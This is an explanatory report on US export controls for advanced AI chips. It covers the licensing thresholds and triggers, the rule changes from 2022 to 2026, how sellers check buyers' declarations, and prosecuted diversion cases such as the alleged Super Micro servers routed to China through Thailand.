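# Export controls on AI chips: declared buyers, real owners and final use

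## Which buyers do US chip export controls exclude, and how does the law define them?

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get US government permission before sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The first controls date from October 2022, and their main target is China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS pursues civil penalties. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, which involve evidence of knowing or willful misconduct, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

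The controls target chips because developers train advanced AI models on large clusters of specialized chips, and BIS holds that such models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. BIS stated in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Chips also suit border controls better than models do because they are physical objects, each with a seller, a carrier and a delivery address. Once somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), copies can go anywhere in the world at once, as BIS pointed out in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

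BIS also has a commercial aim. In 2022 it sought to avoid undercutting American technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade. A ban on all exports would serve the military aim but undermine the commercial one, so the rules have to distinguish between buyers.

### Which chips need a license

The EAR rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP): the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits that each value in the calculation takes up. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values:

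1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 runs at half that speed on 16-bit values, but its score is the same. The formula multiplies speed by bit length so that chips that do many short operations can be compared on one scale with chips that do fewer long ones.

The strictest controls apply to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. They also apply to a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters, so a chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if those circuits cover about 270 square millimeters or less. Without the density test, a designer could avoid these controls by replacing one large chip with several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. A band of somewhat weaker chips, also starting at a TPP of 1,600,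 needs a license for fewer countries.

### What a license is, and why the rules outlast the first sale

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS decides on applications together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and it publishes its review policy in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal unless it can show good reason for approval. Under a "presumption of approval", it should expect a license unless the agencies can show good reason to refuse. Under "case-by-case review", BIS presumes neither outcome. A license exception is a standing permission for a class of sales on stated conditions.

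The US government can still approve exports that require a license. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data cited in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, because controls that applied only at the US border would let the first foreign buyer resell to anyone. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when a server exported to Malaysia is sent on to China. An in-country transfer is a change of holder or use within one foreign country, such as when a data center in Kuala Lumpur sells its servers to a neighboring company. Any of the three can require a license, and whoever carries it out must get that license, even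 a foreign company that has never dealt with BIS.

Many AI chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States. BIS controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. For advanced chips, the rule now applies to every destination, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since November 2026, BIS has also treated a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chip stays in its rack.

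So the law reaches very far, but its definitions don't help BIS find out about a resale in Kuala Lumpur.

### Four facts that trigger a license requirement

A sale of covered chips can require a license based on any one of four things: where the chips are going, whether a party to the sale is on a government list, where the buyer or its parent is headquartered, and how the chips will be used.

The oldest test is destination, and its core is Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Katten counts 24 of them in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Haiti and Zimbabwe. Hong Kong counts as part of China, while nearly every rule names Macau separately. An H100 shipped to a university in Shanghai needs a license regardless of who runs the university. The same now applies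 to most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added in November 2026 because it saw a high risk that chips would be sent on from there. Ownership still matters in those five countries, where recipients with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. Otherwise, the test depends on where the chips are going, which the seller usually knows from the address on the order.

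BIS also names specific foreign parties on its Entity List. A sale needs a license, to the extent that the party's entry specifies, when a listed party is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. The list held about 3,400 parties in September 2025, about 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries.

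According to the November 2025 version of BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), a listing covers a company's branches, which are legally the same company, but does not automatically cover a legally separate subsidiary, parent or sister company. A September 2025 rule had extended listings to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company, but the November FAQs restate the earlier rule. An unlisted affiliate that acts as a front for a listed company probably breaks the law, but somebody has to find that out. BIS can also list an address, and then any company that takes part in a sale from that address needs a license, whatever its name. In each case, the license requirement is triggered when a name or address in the sale documents matches one on the list.

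Under the headquarters test, a license requirement has applied since November 17, 2023 to advanced chips for any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered there. The requirement applies wherever the company operates. In the regulation, BIS gives the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China with a data center elsewhere.

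This trigger, the least well defined of the four, depends on ownership and partly on the location of a headquarters. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates the test without defining "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". The lack of a definition of "headquartered" matters because a company can register in one country, hold its board meetings in a second and employ its managers in a third. On a plain reading, the test is also about parent *companies*. If a Chinese citizen personally owns all the shares in a Singapore firm, that person is the firm's beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls it), but the firm has no parent company in China.

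The last trigger is a forbidden end use. A seller needs a license if it knows that the goods are for a nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons program, even if the buyer has an address in an unrestricted country, appears on no list and has no foreign parent. BIS explains in its FAQs that this requirement still applies after a company comes off the Entity List, although the extra requirements of the listing end. The EAR also restrict other uses, including supercomputers and advanced chip production in D:5 countries. The rule of November 2026 added data centers that give companies from those countries access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is the combined score of about 758 H100s; The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750.

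The end-use rule concerns what happens to the chips, but whether a seller has broken it depends on what the seller knew or had reason to suspect. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A seller must also inquire before shipping if there is a red flag, BIS's term for a circumstance that ought to make a seller suspicious. A seller that has no such knowledge and faces no red flags has not broken the rule, even if the chips are later used to design missiles.

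### How the rules changed, 2022–2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires a license for advanced chips that go to China or to certain companies on the Entity List. |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the performance thresholds to catch chips that designers had built to fall just below the old ones. It extends the destination test to the other D:5 countries and much of the Middle East, and adds the headquarters test. |
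| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with a license requirement for the whole world. |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces, days before companies have to comply, that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200, a strong chip but not its best, to approved customers in China. BIS adjusts its licensing policy in January 2026. |
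| November 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect on November 19. It covers data centers that serve restricted companies, adds the five new destinations and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, came closest to rationing chips instead of sorting buyers. BIS had read credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where no license was required, so it required a license for every destination and then relaxed the requirement country by country. Companies from eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could keep buying without a license. The rules for D:5 countries and Macau did not change. Buyers from everywhere else could place small orders after the seller notified BIS, while larger orders would count against a fixed national allocation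 for 2025 to 2027. Data-center operators that accepted verified security measures could get more. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, puts the limit for small orders at more than 1,500 H100s, over twice the 12 million TPP in the later remote access rule.

A worldwide requirement appealed to BIS because it would have given the agency a record of where large numbers of chips were and who had them, including in countries that raised no suspicion. It is less clear how good that record would have been, because the buyers with the easiest access, those in partner countries, would have vouched for themselves. Each would have qualified by signing a one-time certification that it would not pass the chips, or enough rented computing power to train the most advanced models, to companies from outside the partner group.

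Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement, which took eighteen months. In June 2026 the online federal code, in eCFR's *Regional stability*, still showed the old license requirement for "any destination worldwide". BIS had relied on a press release to tell sellers to ignore it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in May 2026 that the press release was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress.

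The headquarters test originally had its own paragraph in the EAR. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved it into a new worldwide requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing. This left it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that it did, and that the November 2023 requirement had applied all along. BIS added that bona fide data-center operators did not have to switch anything off for the time being. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, noted that before the BIS statement, Chinese AI companies with operations in places such as Malaysia may have bought high-end chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, through their subsidiaries there without a license.

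For a year, the parties to some very large sales seem not to have known which buyers the law excluded. According to Reuters, the same gap also led data centers to multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the computing power.

### The buyer in law and the holder in fact

From May 2025 until November 2026, a company with its headquarters in Singapore, no entry on the Entity List and no parent in an embargoed country could buy any number of H100s without a license, so long as the seller knew of no forbidden use. Megaspeed bought chips from Singapore before and during this period. Authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether some of its chips went on to China, which would be illegal. The place of registration and the delivery address on the original orders would be the same whether or not they did. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company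 in June 2025.

The law decides most sales by the buyer's name, headquarters, parent and declared purpose. The danger that the controls are meant to prevent depends on who ends up with the chips and whose programs run on them. In ordinary trade, the buyer is usually also the final holder and the user. But the declared end user, the company that the sale documents name as the final holder, may pass the chips to somebody else, which is diversion if the rules or the license do not allow it. It may also keep every chip, as the documents say, but rent out the computing power to a restricted company, meaning one that could not have received the chips without a license because of a listing, its headquarters or its ultimate parent.

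## What does a seller check before a chip ships, and why can a false declaration pass?

A seller learns about the declared end user mainly from the buyer, and other documents then repeat what the buyer stated. US law lets the seller rely on the buyer's statements unless something about the sale looks suspicious.

### The route of one server

Suppose a data center near Madrid wants a server with eight H100s. Nobody needs a license if none of the companies involved is restricted and nobody plans a forbidden use. The data center could buy directly from Nvidia, which designs the chips, or from a company that builds servers around them, such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Other customers buy through middlemen. Nvidia sells the chips to a server builder, which sells the server to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI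 Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that there are only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but many small resellers around the world.

Say that the builder and the distributor are in the United States and the reseller is in Madrid. Then the distributor's sale is an export, the reseller's sale is an in-country transfer, and the earlier sales are domestic. Along the way, the companies produce these documents:

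| Document | Who makes or signs it | Who can compare it with something outside the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and commercial invoice | The buyer issues the order, the seller the invoice | The seller and its bank, which see whose account the money comes from |
| End-user statement | An official of the buyer or of the declared end user | The seller, if it searches company registers or visits the site |
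| Electronic export information | The exporter or its freight forwarder, before the server leaves the United States | Customs officers, who can open the crate |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | The carrier or its agent | The carrier, which knows where it delivered the crate |
| Receiving report and inventory log | The warehouse or data center | An inspector who goes to the building |

The exporter files the electronic export information through a government system, which returns a transaction number. The number shows that someone filed but doesn't show that the filing is true. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can read the filings, but the government doesn't disclose them publicly, so the server builder can't look up where its server went. If the builder had assembled the server in Taiwan and shipped it from there to Madrid, there would be no US export filing, although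 the EAR would still apply.

Of these documents, only the end-user statement concerns what the buyer will do with the server. In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS suggests that the statement include the end user's name, the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters of the customer, the end user and any ultimate parent. The customer should also state whether it will use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power, and sign a promise to comply with the EAR and to pass the same obligations on to its own customers.

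These are suggestions. The EAR do require a formal statement, but generally only for license applications that involve certain major military equipment, or where BIS asks for one. Under eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, the signer must have personal knowledge of the facts, authority to bind the company and power to control how it uses the goods, and may not delegate the signature. BIS adds that a name and address preprinted on company letterhead are not evidence of who signed, where the goods are going or what they are for. The rule doesn't require the distributor in the example, which needs no license, to obtain this statement.

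### What a seller has to know

Under the EAR, a seller's awareness of a high probability of diversion counts as knowledge. Investigators can infer that awareness from the seller's "conscious disregard" of facts it had or "willful avoidance" of facts it could have had. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to hold a seller responsible for what it should have noticed, but the definition in force in 2025 still had no such standard.

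Even so, violating the existing standard can be expensive. In July 2025 a US maker of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution over exports to a Chinese entity on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster breaks the sum down into a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. The BIS settlement relied on both what the company knew and what it had reason to know. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) calls this an escalation in how BIS uses the definition of knowledge.

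*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains what BIS expects of an ordinary seller. If the seller receives no information that raises a red flag, it has no general duty to verify what the customer says. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire into it and then review all the information again. It may go ahead if the customer has explained the problem. If it still has reason for concern, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application. If it ships anyway, BIS may treat the unexplained red flag as evidence of knowledge.

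Many of the red flags on the BIS list apply to any product. A customer may decline routine installation, offer cash for a very expensive item, know little about what it is buying, or give a freight forwarder as the final destination. The 2025 guidance added others for AI chips:

- The customer never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The delivery address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use.
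- The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
- The seller can't find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Some of these red flags also fit many honest companies. A cloud provider founded in 2023, for example, has no earlier purchase history, just like a front company. So a seller should not stop a sale over a red flag alone, but should stop it if the buyer's explanation is unsatisfactory.

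BIS also forbids "self-blinding", or cutting off information that would normally reach the company. For example, a sales manager may not tell staff to discourage customers from talking about the real end use. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a firm isn't protected just because only a junior salesman saw a suspicious email. But the ban concerns information that comes to the seller in the normal course of business. A buyer with a plausible website, an adequate data center and an answer to each question may never give the seller a reason to look further.

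### Who is liable after a resale

Once the reseller in Madrid owns the server, Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible for what the reseller does unless they knew it intended to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe this as the current position for sales through distributors and resellers generally. The reseller is liable under the EAR even though it is foreign. BIS can impose a civil penalty on it without another government's consent and can bar it from dealing in goods subject to the EAR. A criminal case is harder because the Justice Department has to get custody of the defendant, which may require extradition. Gathering evidence may also require a foreign government's help to get access to records and buildings abroad.

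BIS's *Part 764* prohibits anyone from selling, transporting, financing or servicing goods if they know that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. Freight forwarders and banks can therefore be liable as well as chip companies, but investigators have to establish what each company knew.

The parties can also shift some of the responsibility by contract. Normally the American seller is the exporter and must determine whether the sale needs a license. Under BIS's *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, the foreign buyer can take over that task in writing, and its agent in the United States then becomes the exporter. The trade regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also let the agent, often a freight forwarder, prepare and file the electronic export information. The seller must still pass on anything it knows that is relevant to the license, and using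 an agent doesn't by itself relieve anyone of responsibility. But if the Madrid reseller sends its own forwarder to collect the server, a company the buyer hired decides whether the sale needs a license.

### Sales inside the United States

The server builder's sale to the distributor is not an export. A sale from a warehouse in North Carolina to a company in Texas requires neither a license nor an export filing. Those requirements arise when somebody sends the chips abroad, and by then the first seller may no longer be involved. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that the rules don't stop Chinese firms from buying chips inside the United States. He wants Congress to require sellers to examine customers well before the goods reach customs.

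When The Wire China asked Lenovo about chips it had sold to Hao Global, a Texas shell company, Lenovo called the transaction "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its paperwork. Hao Global's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, who has pleaded guilty to smuggling, bought 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips) for $10.8 million in October 2024. He got past Lenovo's compliance team by telling it that the baseboards were for an end user in the United States, when the actual buyer was in Shenzhen. The court documents don't indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

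A domestic seller still breaks the law if it sells chips knowing that the buyer will export them illegally, and BIS's 2025 guidance applies several red flags to "domestic or foreign" customers. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), advises companies to identify the end user, and to consider asking for an end-user certificate, even when the customer is American. But no official sees a domestic sale. If the buyer lies, BIS has no export filing at that point to compare with the order, and customs has no crate at a port to open.

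### Why a false declaration can pass

Nearly everything a seller checks comes from the buyer. Suppose the Madrid reseller names a data center that has ordered nothing. The distributor puts the name on its invoice, the forwarder copies it into the export filing, and the carrier prints it on the waybill. If there are no red flags, BIS allows a seller to repeat a customer's statements in the documents it files. These documents will agree because they are all based on the same lie. To discover it, somebody has to call the data center on a number the buyer didn't supply, or go there. BIS recommends that suppliers get a written attestation from the data center, and it calls a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor a best practice, but it doesn't generally require either.

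The seller also checks before delivery, usually only once. A reseller can truthfully declare in March that a server is for Madrid, then receive a better offer in June. Under the EAR, the declaration is a continuing one, so the reseller would have to tell BIS in writing that its intentions had changed, but a reseller that has decided to break the law is unlikely to do so. The seller may get a second chance to check if the customer later asks for repairs or an upgrade. BIS treats such a request as a red flag when there is doubt about whether an earlier shipment had the required license. But Nvidia told The Wire China that it doesn't support or repair restricted products, so a company with diverted chips has little reason to reveal them by asking Nvidia for help.

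The seller also has a financial reason not to check too closely, because it makes money only if the sale goes through. Hsu's second order from Lenovo was worth $55.6 million, and he falsely named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. A seller that questions a plausible answer may turn up a red flag and lose the order. Large penalties give it a reason to ask anyway, but only if it expects investigators to be able to establish what it knew. These incentives don't show that any particular seller deliberately avoided asking. Lenovo says that it has a rigorous compliance program and has cooperated fully with the authorities.

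Even a seller that wants to know more sees only its own part of the chain. Nvidia deals with the server builder, the builder with the distributor, and the distributor with the reseller. Only the reseller deals with the data center. Grunewald told The Wire China that Nvidia could do perfect due diligence and still have its chips diverted because a server builder had not done its own. To address this, BIS treats an order for advanced chips as a red flag if the ultimate owner or user is uncertain. A distributor must therefore ask a reseller who the server is for, but the reseller can invent a customer.

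Sources disagree somewhat about how far the duty goes. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes BIS regulations in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) as requiring exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, which is stricter than BIS's own guidance. C4ADS still finds gaps in enforcement and asks for stronger, consistently enforced checks on intermediaries. Avellar and Grunewald think following every chip through every sale would be infeasible because the sales involve too many companies and jurisdictions.

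### When a false declaration pays

A dishonest reseller can weigh the profit from a false declaration against the risk. On average, lying pays when:

resale premium > probability of detection × loss if detected

The resale premium is the extra money that a restricted company will pay for chips it can't buy legally. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a reseller that buys servers for $10 million and can sell them to a restricted company for $13 million. The premium is $3 million. If investigators catch the reseller before it is paid, it loses the $10 million it spent on the servers and the $3 million premium. It also pays a $1 million fine and suffers legal costs, lost business and the risk of prison, which it values at $6 million. The total loss is $20 million, so the break-even probability is:

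$3 million ÷ $20 million = 15%

If a reseller would gain $3 million from a false declaration and lose $20 million if caught, lying is profitable on average when the chance of detection is below 15%. At 5%, the expected loss is $1 million, so the reseller comes out $2 million ahead on average. To deter the reseller at 5%, the loss would have to exceed $60 million.

The result changes a lot if someone else pays for the servers. In January 2025 a Hong Kong company wired Hsu's firm $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. If the final buyer in the example pays in advance and bears the loss of the servers, the reseller risks only $10 million, and lying is profitable if the chance of detection is below 30%. A shell company with no other business may have even less to lose, although its owner can go to prison.

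The gain, the penalty and the chance of detection are all hard to estimate. Fortune (2026) reports that a New York marketing executive allegedly told his business partner in a message that the trade was "lucrative", with millions to be made. Four people charged over shipments through a Florida company faced maximum sentences of 20 years for evading export controls, 10 for smuggling and 20 for each count of money laundering (Fortune, 2025). Courts may impose much shorter sentences, and a defendant abroad may never appear in court. Nobody knows the probability of detection, because calculating it would require counting the cases that reporters and investigators missed. The research group Epoch AI has to adjust its estimate of diverted chips for those missed cases.

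### What the paperwork achieves

Checking documents is cheap because the sale already produces most of them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor trace a random sample of chips through all of these documents, using language models to read much of the material. BIS already has the authority to review such records, though it is unclear how systematically it does so. The documents also help with later physical checks, since an inspector counting servers in Madrid needs a record of how many should be there.

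A declaration is easier to use across borders than an inspection, because the reseller can sign one in Madrid without a visit from an American official or permission from the Spanish government. Declarations also stop careless buyers. A trading company that has never heard of the EAR learns from the form that it may need a license to resell, and a buyer that truthfully names a parent company in Shenzhen will not get its chips without a license. Buyers who mean to lie have to invent a customer and keep the story consistent, which takes work and leaves evidence. The complaint against the owners of ALX Solutions, a California company, cites freight forwarders listed as the final recipients and payments from companies that were not due to receive any of the goods.

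Part 764 also forbids anyone to make a false or misleading statement in connection with an export, whether directly to an official or through another person. If the reseller lies to the distributor and the distributor repeats the lie in good faith, the reseller has still broken the law. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors can charge the lie even if they never find the chips. The signed statement prevents the reseller from claiming that nobody asked.

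These advantages matter most with buyers who are honest, careless or clumsy. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of documentation checks "Low", the bottom of their three grades, meaning the checks can reveal problems, but a moderately resourced adversary acting alone could defeat them. People can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures, so Avellar and Grunewald expect the checks to work on their own only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. The rating is their judgment, which they did not test by, for example, sending sellers orders with invented end users and counting how many shipped.

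## How have chips been diverted from the buyers named in the papers?

Since late 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have charged people over AI chips that went to China, or nearly did, after sale documents gave a false end user or destination. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, remains under investigation. Two men, Alan Hao Hsu in Texas and Ting-Wei Sun in New York, have pleaded guilty. Apart from those pleas, the accounts of the schemes rest mainly on prosecutors' allegations. These accounts also cover only discovered schemes, which may have been less well run than those that escaped detection.

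### Front companies in Texas and Florida

Hsu's case is part of Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Houston that became public in December 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

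Lenovo's compliance team asked Hsu who would use the chips, and he lied. The team also couldn't see where his money came from. Lenovo's customer was a Texas company, but The Dallas Express reports that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Hsu's bank was better placed than Lenovo to notice that foreign money was paying for goods supposedly meant for an American user.

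Prosecutors say the group then disguised the chips by labelling them with the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", according to FedAgent's *Law Enforcement Busts $160M AI Chip Smuggling Ring Sending Nvidia Tech*. Because the shipping papers were also falsified, an officer who compared them with the box might not have detected the deception.

Two more men face charges in the same operation: Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese citizen who owned a technology company in New York. According to Arnold & Porter, prosecutors accuse them of conspiring separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. The Department of Justice says authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the operation. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

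The Florida case involves a much smaller front company, Janford Realtor of Tampa. The Department of Justice alleges that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and a partner named Li, conspired with two other people from September 2023 to November 2025 to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, Janford never took part in a real estate deal. According to Fortune's account of the indictment, the conspirators first found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company.

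Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly took 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China. Law enforcement stopped the next two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s, according to the Department of Justice. Tom's Hardware puts the wire transfers from China at $3.89 million. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that investigators also accuse the defendants of writing fake contracts to mislead the authorities about the chips' destination.

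Janford, a realtor, ordered supercomputers, and BIS has long treated goods that don't suit the buyer's line of business as a red flag. But one of Janford's suppliers was Brian Raymond, the founder of an AI hardware distributor in Alabama, who is also a defendant. His company bought the chips legally and then sold them to Janford. If the charges are true, the check on the buyer at that sale was useless, because Raymond should have made it and already knew what it would find. Raymond's own suppliers saw an order from an American distributor that dealt in this kind of hardware.

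Prosecutors announced the charges against all four defendants in November 2025. The payments in the Florida case are far smaller than the sums in New York, where the accused include a founder of the company that built the servers.

### Super Micro and its buyer in Thailand

On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected to the server builder Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The servers in the case contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, and no one involved had a license to send them to China.

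The sale documents named a Southeast Asian company as the end user. Prosecutors call it Company-1. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route:

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 what to order.
2. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan.
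3. The servers went from Taiwan to Company-1.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records stating that Company-1 would use the servers itself.

In May 2026 Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI program, and reported that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among the final customers. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Alibaba said that it had no business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and that its data centers had never used banned Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. OBON's chief executive also denied involvement, according to Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp.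 Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*. The indictment charges neither Company-1 nor Super Micro.

### What the $2.5 billion covers

The indictment gives two figures that measure different things, though news reports often describe the case as the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of technology.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, including servers assembled outside the United States. At least $510 million worth went on to China, a figure that covers only servers assembled in the United States and only the period from late April to mid-May 2025.

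Servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion worth that Company-1 bought over two years, allegedly left for China in about three weeks. If prosecutors are right, the total value of the diverted servers is between those two figures. They say "massive quantities" went to China but don't put a value on all of them. The pace of shipments in those three weeks fits their claim that the scheme grew more brazen, but it doesn't show much about how much was diverted in other months.

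The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* doesn't make clear how many servers were diverted. It quotes an FBI official who refers to "hundreds of servers" diverted to Chinese customers, but it also describes thousands of dummy servers that stood in for servers already in China.

### A buyer with nowhere to run its servers

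Anyone who buys $2.5 billion worth of AI servers needs a place to run them. Suppose that each cost $500,000, so that Company-1 bought 5,000. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts:

5,000 × 10 kilowatts = 50 megawatts

That is the load of a large data center, not counting cooling. If the servers were cheaper, there would have been more of them and a higher load. Yet Company-1 showed its servers to inspectors in rented warehouses.

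Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space.

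Super Micro says these people deceived it. It cut ties with them, Liaw left the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation. In August 2026 the company said the review had found no knowledge of the alleged scheme among its current senior management, as UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports. Shareholders sued the company for securities fraud in March. They allege that it concealed how much it relied on sales to China that broke US export law.

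The leases were documents from the buyer, and an honest employee might have seen through them by calling the landlord or asking how much electricity the building had. But BIS didn't add its red flag about a data center's power, cooling and space until May 2025, when most of the $510 million worth of servers may already have left. OBON also had a plausible reason to buy. In May 2024 it announced plans to deploy Super Micro servers for Siam AI Cloud, which later became an official Nvidia cloud partner. Those plans could explain large orders, but they are a weaker explanation for servers that were supposedly still in a warehouse in December 2025.

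Nvidia responded to the Bloomberg report in general terms, telling Reuters that it expects its partners to comply strictly at every level and that it would keep working with the government to enforce the rules. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the company has also said repeatedly that it can't see what happens to hardware once it leaves authorized channels. Nvidia was one sale further from OBON than Super Micro was, but neither statement addresses whether anyone at Nvidia should have wondered where so many servers would go.

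Another federal case suggests that a chip maker can sometimes find out more. In October 2023 a man named English ordered servers from a builder, supposedly for a company in Thailand. A California company made the chips for 600 of them. According to the Department of Justice, the chip maker reviewed the order in early February 2024 and could not verify the Thai end user, and the purchase never went through. In April English ordered 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company and signed a certificate stating that this company was the end user, but that sale also failed.

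The chip maker in that case asked about the company buying from its own customer, the server builder. The same question might not have stopped OBON's orders, because OBON is a real company with a public AI project. A chip maker would also have had to ask about OBON's buildings.

### The dummy servers

Prosecutors say that when Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the servers it came to inspect had already gone to China. The conspirators had allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas in their place.

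In December 2025 the Commerce Department did its own inspection of Company-1's purchases. Beforehand, Sun and a broker unboxed some of the same dummies in a rented warehouse. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, put them on the dummies and the boxes, and then packed the dummies into Super Micro boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports.

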